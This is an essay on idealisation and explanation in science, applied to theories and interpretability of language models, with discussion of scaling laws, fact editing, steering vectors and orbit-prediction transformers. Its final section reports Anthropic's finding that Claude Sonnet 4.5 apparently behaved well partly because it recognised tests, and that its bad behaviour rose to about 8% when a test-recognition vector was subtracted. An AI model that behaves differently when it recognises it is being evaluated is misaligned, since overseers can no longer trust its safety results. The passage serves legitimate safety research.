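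The ecologist Richard Levins described a similar trade-off in "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology" (1966). He argued that no model of a complex system can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A fisheries model, for example, might describe one stock of fish realistically and precisely but be useless for any other. Levins preferred to give up precision. He also wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," by which he meant that we should compare several models that simplify in different ways and trust the results they share.

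The ideal gas law is general and precise but unrealistic. The statement that attraction between molecules lowers the pressure is general and realistic but imprecise. Van der Waals's equation seems to escape this trade-off between generality, realism and precision. It becomes the ideal gas law when *a* and *b* are zero, so it is more general than that law as well as more realistic. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober used this kind of case against Levins in 1993. However, the extra realism requires measuring two constants for each gas.

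If Levins is right, a theory of summarising couldn't simultaneously cover every kind of report, specify exactly which summaries are acceptable, and be realistic about how people write them. But the same would be true of theories about fish, so this trade-off isn't specific to language.

In "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007), Michael Weisberg treated completeness as one ideal among several. Modelers who follow it try to represent every property of a system, and everything that causes those properties, as accurately as possible. A physicist who adds the size and attraction of molecules to the ideal gas model, and plans to add their shape next, is following this ideal even if she never expects to finish. Other modelers want only the main causes or the best predictions, and do not intend to restore what they left out.

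Scientists may also build several models of the same thing that can't all be true. Ladyman and Nefdt give climate forecasting as an example, and quote Weisberg's remark that this strategy doesn't involve "expecting a single best model to be generated." They think philosophers now widely agree that models are usually idealised and incomplete, and that different models suit different purposes. A Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit treats the planet and the Sun as points and ignores Mercury's magnetic field. Someone studying how Mercury interacts with the solar wind needs a model that includes that field.

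### How a falsehood might help

Catherine Elgin argued in *True Enough* (2017) that some falsehoods contribute to understanding and are not merely tolerated by scientists. She called them "felicitous falsehoods". An ideal gas, she thought, works somewhat like a paint sample, which draws attention to a colour that a wall could have. The ideal gas draws attention to a feature it shares with real gases, whose pressure also comes from moving molecules hitting the sides of their container. A record of every molecule's path would be truer, but nobody could tell from it where the pressure comes from.

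Angela Potochnik went further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), describing idealisation in science as "rampant and unchecked" because scientists idealise nearly everything and often make little effort to correct it later. She argued that they do so because the world is complex and people's minds are limited. People look for causal patterns, regularities in how changing one thing affects another, and these can have exceptions. The ideal gas law captures the pattern that squeezing a gas raises its pressure, even in the one-litre bottle, where the pressure it predicts is more than a tenth too high. Potochnik concluded that science aims at understanding, and that this aim can conflict with truth.

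### Why success seems to need truth

Scientific realists think that successful theories are at least roughly true, including about things we can't observe. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Van Fraassen replied that there is nothing to explain, because scientists discard the theories that fail. But this explains only why the theories still in use have worked so far, not why a particular theory keeps working in cases nobody had tried.

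Van der Waals's theory is good evidence for the realists. In his theory, a gas can turn into a liquid because its molecules attract one another, whereas an ideal gas never does, however much it is compressed. His equation also implies that above a certain temperature no pressure can liquefy the gas. Later scientists used an extension of his theory to guide attempts to liquefy hydrogen and helium, and it would be strange for this to work if molecules didn't attract one another. But the theory gets some details wrong. It implies that *PV*/*nRT* is 0.375 for every gas at the point where the difference between gas and liquid disappears, while the measured value for carbon dioxide is about 0.27.

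Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that many theories had succeeded even though their central claims were false. For example, Pierre-Simon Laplace used a theory in which heat is a fluid to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound in air. Realists such as Stathis Psillos answered that Laplace's calculation requires only that heat has no time to escape when sound compresses the air, which is true whether or not heat is a fluid.

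Ladyman and Nefdt are similarly cautious. One successful prediction doesn't show that a model has captured how things depend on one another, but realists take persistent success as a sign that it has. Even Earth-centred astronomy captured some real regularities. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, fitted the observations as well as Copernicus's did.

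A theory's success therefore supports the parts that produced it, but often gives little support to the rest. If a theory of a network predicts the effects of hundreds of new interventions, some of what it implies about the network's internals is probably right.

### Does understanding require true beliefs?

Other philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, hold that nobody can understand something through beliefs that are false in the important respects. For example, Newton showed that if the particles of a gas stayed in place and repelled their neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them, halving the gas's volume would double its pressure. Halving the volume of real air also very nearly doubles its pressure. But someone who believed that the particles of air stay in place would not understand why air presses on its container, however well she predicted the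 pressure.

Elgin can agree about this case, since the ideal gas has moving molecules, as real gases do, and Newton's model doesn't. But then her view also requires something to be true. Michael Strevens gave an account of what that is in *Depth* (2008), where he argued that an idealisation indicates which factors make no difference. Setting the size and attraction of molecules to zero conveys that they hardly matter, which is true in 22.4 litres but false in one litre, where the ideal gas law misleads anyone who needs the actual pressure.

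Potochnik would reply that scientists also idealise away factors that matter a great deal. They do seem to do this. Still, someone who uses the ideal gas law for the one-litre bottle understands only what the law gets right, such as the effect of squeezing the gas. Both sides allow false assumptions in a theory that gives understanding, and both need the theory to be right about something. They disagree mainly about whether the false assumptions themselves are part of what a person understands.

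On either view, a theory of language can contain convenient falsehoods, such as a grammar's infinitely many sentences.

### Which details must a mechanism include?

David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a stricter standard for explaining how something works in 2011, the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint, which Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) describe in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*. Under this constraint, a model explains a system only if at least some of its variables correspond to parts or activities of the system, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causes in it. A model that only relates inputs to outputs describes the system without explaining it. Craver's example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of how a nerve cell's voltage changes, which was very accurate but did not specify the mechanism that lets charged particles through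 the cell's membrane.

By this standard, the formula *PV* = *nRT* alone explains nothing about the mechanism. Van der Waals's equation explains a little, because *a* and *b* correspond roughly to the attraction between molecules and the volume they take up.

Craver and Kaplan argued in "Are More Details Better?" (2020) that a complete explanation doesn't have to include every detail. On their account, an explanation always concerns a contrast, such as why one thing happened and not another. It is complete for that contrast when it includes all the details that make a difference to it, and no others. To explain why the pressure in the one-litre bottle is about 22 atmospheres and not 24.6, one needs to know the size and attraction of the molecules, but not where any particular molecule is.

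This makes completeness much easier, at least for one contrast at a time. For example, the circuit for Mary and John explains much more about why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" and not "John" than about why it predicts "Mary" and not "the". Similarly, someone might be able to explain completely why a summary of the library report begins with the vote and not the budget gap, without being able to explain the rest of the summary.

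A complete theory of summarising would have to include an answer to every such question. It could be enormous even if each answer were short, because different contrasts may depend on different details. Craver and Kaplan's standard therefore gives no reason to expect a complete theory of the whole task, but it does show that someone can completely explain something worth knowing without one.

### Real patterns

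Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a middle position between treating a theory as a convenient fiction and requiring it to match the hidden parts of the world. For Dennett, a pattern is real if using it gives a shorter description or better predictions than listing the details. Listing the position and velocity of every molecule in the bottle would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. The gas laws give the pressure from the amount, volume and temperature, plus a few constants, so the pattern they describe is real even though no single molecule has a pressure or a temperature.

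A pattern can be real even if its description has errors. Dennett imagined two people who see different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and who both do well by betting on their predictions. He thought there need not be a further fact about which pattern is right. Someone might likewise prefer the ideal gas law for large containers and van der Waals's equation for small ones.

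Futrell and Mahowald use Dennett's term "real patterns" for the patterns that linguists describe, which they take to be real even where no single mechanism corresponds to them. In a reply, *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman relate such patterns to what could and couldn't happen, and question whether language technology and formal linguistics will converge on the same ones. They also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether Futrell and Mahowald have Dennett's idea backwards. In Dennett's best-known example, the Game of Life, complicated moving shapes emerge from a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe a tidy theory of a messy underlying system.

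Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to that belief. Yet knowing what people believe is very useful for predicting what they will do. The gas example also supports their view, since the paths of the molecules are hopelessly complicated but the law describing the gas as a whole is simple. But the facts needed for summarising aren't interchangeable the way molecules are, so the comparison with a gas may suit grammar better than summarising.

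In his reply to Futrell and Mahowald, Millière thinks they concede too much. He argues that language models implement specific algorithms to solve linguistic tasks, and that causal abstraction lets researchers test whether these are the algorithms linguists proposed. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for the method but expect it to give less clear answers. They point out that flexible methods can find structure that isn't there, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows, and suspect that people will have to get used to "shades of gray" about which algorithm a model uses.

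The disagreement is partly about how much a theory has to get right. To describe which sentences people accept, a theory only needs to capture a real pattern, and it can be true without matching any mechanism. But a theory that explains how a network produces those sentences has to be right about the network's internals, which Dennett's test doesn't establish. Passing the test doesn't make a theory complete either, because a real pattern can leave many cases unexplained.

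### Understanding a subject through an opaque network

Philosophers have used these ideas to ask whether scientists can use a neural network they don't understand to understand something else. Emily Sullivan argued in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022) that they can. She thought the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the network to its subject, which she called link uncertainty. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs is supported by a great deal of independent evidence that the appearance of skin is related to disease. There is very little evidence that faces are related to sexual orientation, and knowing more about the internals of a network that supposedly detects it from faces wouldn't supply that evidence.

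Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in "The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning" that this depends on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, a person understands a subject by knowing things about it and grasping some connections between them, which may only be statistical. An opaque network can help with that. Understanding why something happens is more demanding, and they argued that people can't get it from a network they don't understand.

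Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, show that even understanding the network may not be enough to understand the phenomenon it predicts. An explanation can be faithful to a reliable model without revealing how the phenomenon works. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Even if both were perfect, the model might not work the way the phenomenon does.

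Suppose a network learns to predict the pressure of carbon dioxide perfectly from a large set of measurements, and researchers discover that it stores some values and draws smooth curves between them. Their explanation of the model would be faithful, but they would learn nothing about molecules from it. To learn about the molecules, they would need other evidence, such as experiments on the gas itself. Oh and Jin think that with such support, researchers can use an explanation of the model to form a hypothesis worth testing about the phenomenon.

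For language, how serious this gap is depends on what the theory is about. It is serious for anyone who studies a language model to learn how people summarise. It doesn't arise for a theory of the network, because the network is then the phenomenon being explained. It hardly arises for a theory of the task, because if a network always summarised acceptably, a correct account of its procedure would also correctly describe one way to do the task.

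### What language models show to be possible

A how-possibly explanation shows how something could come about, and a how-actually explanation identifies what really produced it. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that language models can already provide how-possibly explanations of human language, even if they work nothing like a brain.

They compare language models to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate areas even when the threshold was only about a third. The model undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it didn't show why any real city is segregated.

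Linguists also make claims about what is necessary, for example that children couldn't learn certain rules without innate knowledge of grammar. A language model that learned such a rule without that knowledge would be a counterexample. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, the results so far are mixed. One 2025 study found that many models did poorly on several difficult constructions and often learned natural patterns less readily than patterns that no known language has. Another found that models trained to follow instructions could generally judge sentences by their hierarchical structure.

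One clear success would count for more than several failures, because a failure may only show that one particular model couldn't learn the rule. But a success is convincing only if the learning conditions are realistic, and standard models learn from far more words than any child hears. Suzuki and Sugawara note that some models trained on no more than 100 million words, which is closer to a child's experience, have done well on grammar tests, although many of the best went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

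A how-actually explanation would require much more. Suzuki and Sugawara use a version of Kaplan and Craver's standard that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins revised to allow for abstraction. Under this standard, a model has to receive the same kind of input as people, do the task and predict how people behave. Its internal states also have to match theirs about as directly as one person's brain matches another's. Object-recognition networks come fairly close, since their successive layers match successive stages of visual processing in primates. Language models still fall short, in part because they underestimate how much certain ambiguous sentences slow readers down. Neuroscientists also don't know the stages of language processing in the brain well enough to say what a good match would be.

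### Virtues, purposes and truth

If an explanation doesn't have to be complete, people need a way to choose between incomplete ones. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two groups of researchers who gave inconsistent explanations of how a network did the same task. It proposes choosing between explanations by their explanatory virtues, which it defines as properties that reliably indicate truth. These virtues include accuracy, simplicity, connecting observations that seemed unrelated, and fruitfulness, which is success with data that weren't available when someone proposed the explanation.

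Another virtue is that a good explanation should be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. *Evaluating Explanations* turns this into a score for an explanation *E*,

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*,

where accuracy is the probability that *E* gives to the data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

Suppose that each measurement of the gas's pressure has an error of about 1%, that van der Waals's equation is right, and that its two constants add 20 bits of complexity. In the one-litre bottle, a single measurement favours his equation by about 90 bits on average, which more than offsets the added complexity. In 22.4 litres, each measurement favours it by only about 0.15 bits, so someone with fewer than about 130 measurements should expect a better score from the ideal gas law, even though it is false.

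So a virtue that indicates truth in the long run can favour a false theory when the data are limited. Van Fraassen would object more fundamentally that simplicity is a reason to use a theory, not to believe it. This is fair against simplicity alone, but fruitfulness is harder to dismiss, for the same reason that van der Waals's success with condensation was impressive.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on who wants it and which concepts they already have. For instance, a common method for finding features in a network assumes that only a few are active at a time and that each is a direction in the activations, so researchers who use it have adopted a theory before they look at any results. The best explanation also depends on its purpose, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

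This is compatible with their requirement that explanations in mechanistic interpretability refer to real things inside the network, because a purpose can determine how precise an explanation needs to be without determining whether it is correct. For example, the ideal gas law is precise enough for filling a balloon but not for designing a small cylinder, though the purpose does not change the actual pressure in the cylinder.

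Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply a similar view to the parts of a network. The same method may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on the researchers' settings. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct division, since biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is real. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

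This is convincing when the accounts differ only in detail, like a law about pressure and a description of molecules, but the researchers' purposes can't determine which of two conflicting theories is right.

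## Do explanation, prediction and control need the same theory?

On the competing view, a theory of an AI system only has to be useful for explanation, prediction or control. But something useful for one of these purposes can be useless for another. A falling barometer reading, for example, helps people predict a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, and changing the reading wouldn't prevent it. If the same is true of theories of language models, "useful" may not be a single standard.

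### What each use requires

Prediction requires accuracy on new cases, which means estimating P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome *y* given an observed *x*. Control requires an intervention that reliably has the intended effect, so it depends on P(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone brings *x* about. With a barometer, P(storm | low needle) is high, but P(storm | do(low needle)) is only the usual probability of a storm, because pushing the needle down doesn't affect the weather.

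Explanation answers why-questions. The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that it does this by answering what-if questions about how the outcome would have changed if something else had been different. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recount a standard example. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. On Woodward's account, this is because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but changing the shadow, for example by tilting the ground it falls on, would not change the pole's height.

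Explanation and control are close on this account, since both concern interventions. But people can explain a storm by air pressure they can't change. They can also control something before they can explain it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered how it relieves pain.

The best predictor may be a poor explanation. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman contrasted colleagues who assume a form for the process behind their data with those who treat the process as unknown and look for whatever predicts best. He gave decision trees, which classify cases with a series of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine many such trees, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. He also noted that very different models often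 predict about equally well, so accuracy alone doesn't show which is right. Still, Breiman thought that a more accurate model contains more reliable information about the process, even if it is hard to extract.

Galit Shmueli explained in "To Explain or to Predict?" (2010) why even a true model can predict worse than a false one. The expected squared error of a prediction is

noise + bias² + estimation variance.

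Bias is error from using the wrong model, and estimation variance is error from having too little data to fit the model. Bias matters most for explanation, but only the total error matters for prediction.

Suppose putting the vote first in a summary raises readers' ratings by one point on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 10. Researchers already know the average rating for ordinary summaries. If they estimate the effect from 50 ratings of summaries that put the vote first, their expected squared error on new ratings is 100 + 100/50 = 102. If they wrongly assume no effect, it is 100 + 1² = 101. Estimating the effect gives better predictions only with more than 100 ratings. But a model that assumes no effect cannot help an editor decide whether to put the vote first.

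### Predicting without explaining

Scaling laws give some of the most reliable predictions that anyone can make about language models. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how a network's final loss, its average prediction error on new data, falls predictably as developers increase its size, its training data or the computation they use. For a network with *N* parameters and plenty of data, the law has the form

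loss = (*c*/*N*)^α,

where *c* and α are constants. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that α is about 0.076 for language models, so ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 16%.

Nobody knows why the loss follows such a law. Simon and colleagues list several proposals that attribute the law to the number of ways the data vary, how networks pack features together, or power laws in the tasks themselves. None reliably predicts α in advance across realistic settings.

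By Woodward's standard, a scaling law explains a little, because researchers can use it to answer questions such as how much lower the loss would have been with twice the data. It also helps with control, since developers use scaling laws to divide their computing power between a larger network and more text. But the loss is an average over all text and reveals little about any one task. Suppose an important skill, such as recognising the main point of a report, matters for one word in 10,000 and cuts the loss on those words by 5 bits. The average falls by only 0.0005 bits, too little to notice on the curve.

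An experiment with planets distinguishes prediction from explanation more clearly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to forecast orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. In new solar systems, its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions.

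The researchers then trained the model further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A model that already relied on this law should have needed few examples. For our solar system, the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. From the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the right law every time.

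Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that usually proposed legal moves often made errors in reconstructing the board that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

The Transmitter's opinion essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* concludes that the orbit model could forecast points of light in the sky but could never send a rocket to the moon. The test may have been somewhat unfair, because the orbit model saw only paths, while the comparison model was given the masses. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, so the paths contain little information about the masses. Still, a model that used Newton's law should have made the force depend on distance, and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

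Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that changes to the training can fix the failure. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the model would learn to tolerate errors. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. Two are enough for Newton's mechanics, because for a short time step Δ*t*

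**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where **r** is the planet's position and the acceleration **a** follows from the law of gravity.

When the model's input was limited to two positions, a probe could read the force from its activations with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.999. With 100 positions, the *R*² for the force was only about 0.9, but the probe could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an *R*² of 0.998. The second model's method seemed to resemble that of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained why they have that shape.

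The Keplerian model also made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. So someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month should prefer the ellipse. Someone who wants to know what happens when a rocket fires its engine needs the force, since the rocket's earlier positions don't reveal its new orbit. (Since this evidence comes from probes, it doesn't prove that either model uses these quantities.)

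A theory of a language model could have the same limitation as the ellipse. Someone could train a second network to predict whether a summariser will mention the budget, and that network might be right about almost every ordinary report. But the person who trained it still wouldn't know why the summariser mentions the budget, or what the summariser would do with a new kind of report.

### Knowing where a fact is stored

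Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the intuitive idea that the place to change a fact in a language model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located the facts by causal tracing. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that bring "Seattle" back carry the fact.

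ROME edits facts by changing one matrix of parameters in a chosen layer. For example, an edit might make a language model output that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

Tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked, contrary to the natural assumption that edits work best in the layers tracing picks out. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

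Tracing had so little left to explain partly because ROME achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible change in every layer tested except the last. But tracing was hardly more helpful with other editing methods, or when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact. In those experiments it explained at most about another 3% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. A transformer builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Knowing which layers store a fact therefore doesn't tell someone which layer is best to edit.

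The tracing results can still be correct. They show what restoring certain activations would do, while someone editing the model wants to know what changing certain parameters would do. Both are what-if questions, so an explanation may meet Woodward's standard by answering the first without answering the second, which is the one that matters for control.

The experiments covered only short factual statements and two fairly small models, and Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing eventually. Later work supports this view. In "Mechanistic Unlearning" (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues reported that edits were more robust when they targeted the components that look up a fact than when they targeted the components with the largest effect on the output. Researchers had identified the lookup components by studying how models recall facts. After these edits, the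 old fact was less likely to reappear when the model was trained further or asked for the fact in a different format. A more detailed explanation therefore helped to guide control, although a map of the layers had not.

### Steering without understanding

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour while knowing very little about how it works. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the model's activations as it writes. The simplest way to get one is to run the model on some texts that express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and on others that don't, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. If **h** stands for the activations and **w** for this difference, the steered activations are

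**h** + α**w**,

where α sets the strength. The method requires no theory of how the model represents bridges or what the later layers do with the change.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors with other ways of controlling a model. It used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. Most methods had 144 training examples per concept. The researchers gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make each response include a particular concept. A language model then gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

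They also tested how well the methods could detect whether a text expresses a concept. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Detection (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

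LoRA trains a model further on examples using little compute. ReFT-r1, which the researchers introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. A sparse autoencoder finds features in a model's activations without a list of concepts to look for, and another language model then labels the features.

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues chose the autoencoder's features by how well they detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. As with causal tracing, knowing which activations go with a concept didn't show how best to change the model's behaviour.

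Prompting steered best, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that the comparison can seem unfair to the other methods, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. They also found that sparse autoencoders steer much better with better labels. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on online forum posts, and kept the best matches among features that seemed likely to affect the output. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting. Knowing more precisely what a feature stands for probably helped, although some of the gain may come from selecting features for their effect on the output.

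People who can control a model but can't explain why their method works have to discover its side effects by testing. In AxBench, for example, every vector made the models worse at following instructions as the researchers increased its strength. Doctors similarly learned from experience that aspirin could make the stomach bleed, and Vane's discovery later helped to explain why.

### A theory of training instead of skills

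Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning, but not a theory of each skill a network learns. Their proposed "learning mechanics" would describe how training proceeds, mostly through averages over many parameters and examples. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They say the theory shouldn't try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless.

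Some of its predictions are already precise. In training, each step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½*s*θ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and *s* is the curvature. The slope is then *s*θ, so one step changes θ to

θ − η*s*θ = (1 − η*s*)θ.

If the curvature of the loss is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. When researchers train a network on all of its data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

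Simon and colleagues give other examples. In networks without nonlinear steps, mathematicians can sometimes calculate the order in which the network will learn patterns in the data, starting with the strongest. Theorists have also worked out how to scale a network so that the best learning rate for a narrow version remains nearly the best for a wide one. Developers can then tune the learning rate on the narrow network and use it on the wide one, so the same theory supports both prediction and control. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

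None of this explains much about a particular language task. The curvature rises to 2/η in networks that learn to classify photographs, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the network is learning. A fact that holds for every task can't explain how summarising differs from translating, though researchers welcome such universal behaviour because it suggests a simple explanation. Simon and colleagues agree that learning mechanics by itself will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

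A theory of training might still lead to a theory of summarising if it came with a theory of the training data. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which produced its own data, a language model learns from trillions of words that people wrote. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems, and suggest that a small set of statistics may determine what a network learns. If that were true of text, a theory of training could explain a lot about language. But if summarising depends on many separate facts about libraries, budgets and mayors, the theory would explain how a network learns such facts but not what they are.

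Learning mechanics could also help people study individual skills. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in a network's activations, and a theory of training might show when this is true. Simon and colleagues compare the role of learning mechanics to that of evolution in biology. Evolution explains why so many animals have eyes, which helps biologists who study a particular eye, but they still have to examine that eye to learn how it works.

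### One standard or three?

A theory can be useful for explanation, prediction or control, and these three standards overlap. An explanation in Woodward's sense implies predictions about some interventions, and control requires correctly predicting the effect of the intervention that someone actually makes. But a theory that does well by one standard may do poorly by another.

Suppose a newspaper's summariser often leaves out what a council's decision will cost. To predict how often, an editor can check 400 summaries. If 80 of them omit the cost, she can expect the same omission in about 20% of summaries of similar reports, give or take four percentage points. To control it, she can add an instruction to the prompt and count the omissions again. She may not need to know more until the paper starts using the summariser for court cases. If she then learned that the summariser tends to drop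 figures that appear late in a report, she would know to check whether it also drops fines and prison terms. But this explanation might not suggest a better remedy than the instruction she already uses.

People who judge theories by their usefulness have to say what the theory is for, because different uses can favor different theories. A company planning its next model should trust a scaling law over an account of circuits, while a linguist studying how networks represent grammar has no reason to prefer the method that steers best. The purpose also determines what counts as evidence. A vector that makes a model more polite doesn't show how the model produces politeness, and an accurate description of how it does so may not make the model easier to change.

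Posner and colleagues propose reuniting prediction and explanation by building networks out of reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some variables and a function that changes them. Researchers could then run the mechanisms to make predictions and identify them to explain the results. They argue that a network has to learn this structure in training, because nobody can extract a mechanism it never learned. The orbit experiments support this, since limiting the model to two positions made it represent the force. But the limit also made its forecasts worse, so anyone who only needed forecasts would have a reason to choose the model without it.

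A complete and true theory of a network would remove most of these conflicts, because it would specify what the network does in every case, including after every intervention. People might still have to search for the best intervention, or estimate some of the theory's constants from too little data. But the other conflicts in this section arise because partial theories leave out different things. Someone who gives up on a complete theory may therefore need several theories of the same network, and the one that best predicts its behaviour may not be the one that shows how to change it.

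## Should interpretability aim at complete understanding or at what is useful now?

Researchers who study the internals of language models disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Some want to explain a network completely, even if that takes many years. Others would rather solve particular problems with whatever partial understanding they can get, and a few think looking for mechanisms is a mistake. The dispute sharpened in 2025, when a leading team publicly dropped the goal of complete explanation.

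### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Neel Nanda, who led the study of how a small network does modular addition, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, the team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems whose solution would help make powerful AI safe, and judges its work by proxy tasks. Researchers can try a proxy task on today's models and get a clear result, and success should be evidence of progress on the real problem, which usually concerns future models. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability. The team will use any method that works, including methods that don't look inside the model.

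The team's main example is Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% on tests that give a model the opportunity to behave badly. But the model had also become better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised these. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, after which the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. Barez and colleagues point out that the vector doesn't fully explain how the model recognises tests, but that subtracting it was enough to change the behaviour in a way that mattered for safety.

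The 8% figure is open to doubt because the vector might also carry concepts related to bad behaviour. If it does, subtracting it could have caused some of what the researchers observed. Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely here but important to check.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on these feature-finding tools, and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew what to conclude from this, because perfect accuracy was unattainable and nobody could say how much error was acceptable. The team learned more when it tried to use the features. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. AI Frontiers reports that the autoencoders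 did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They were more helpful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

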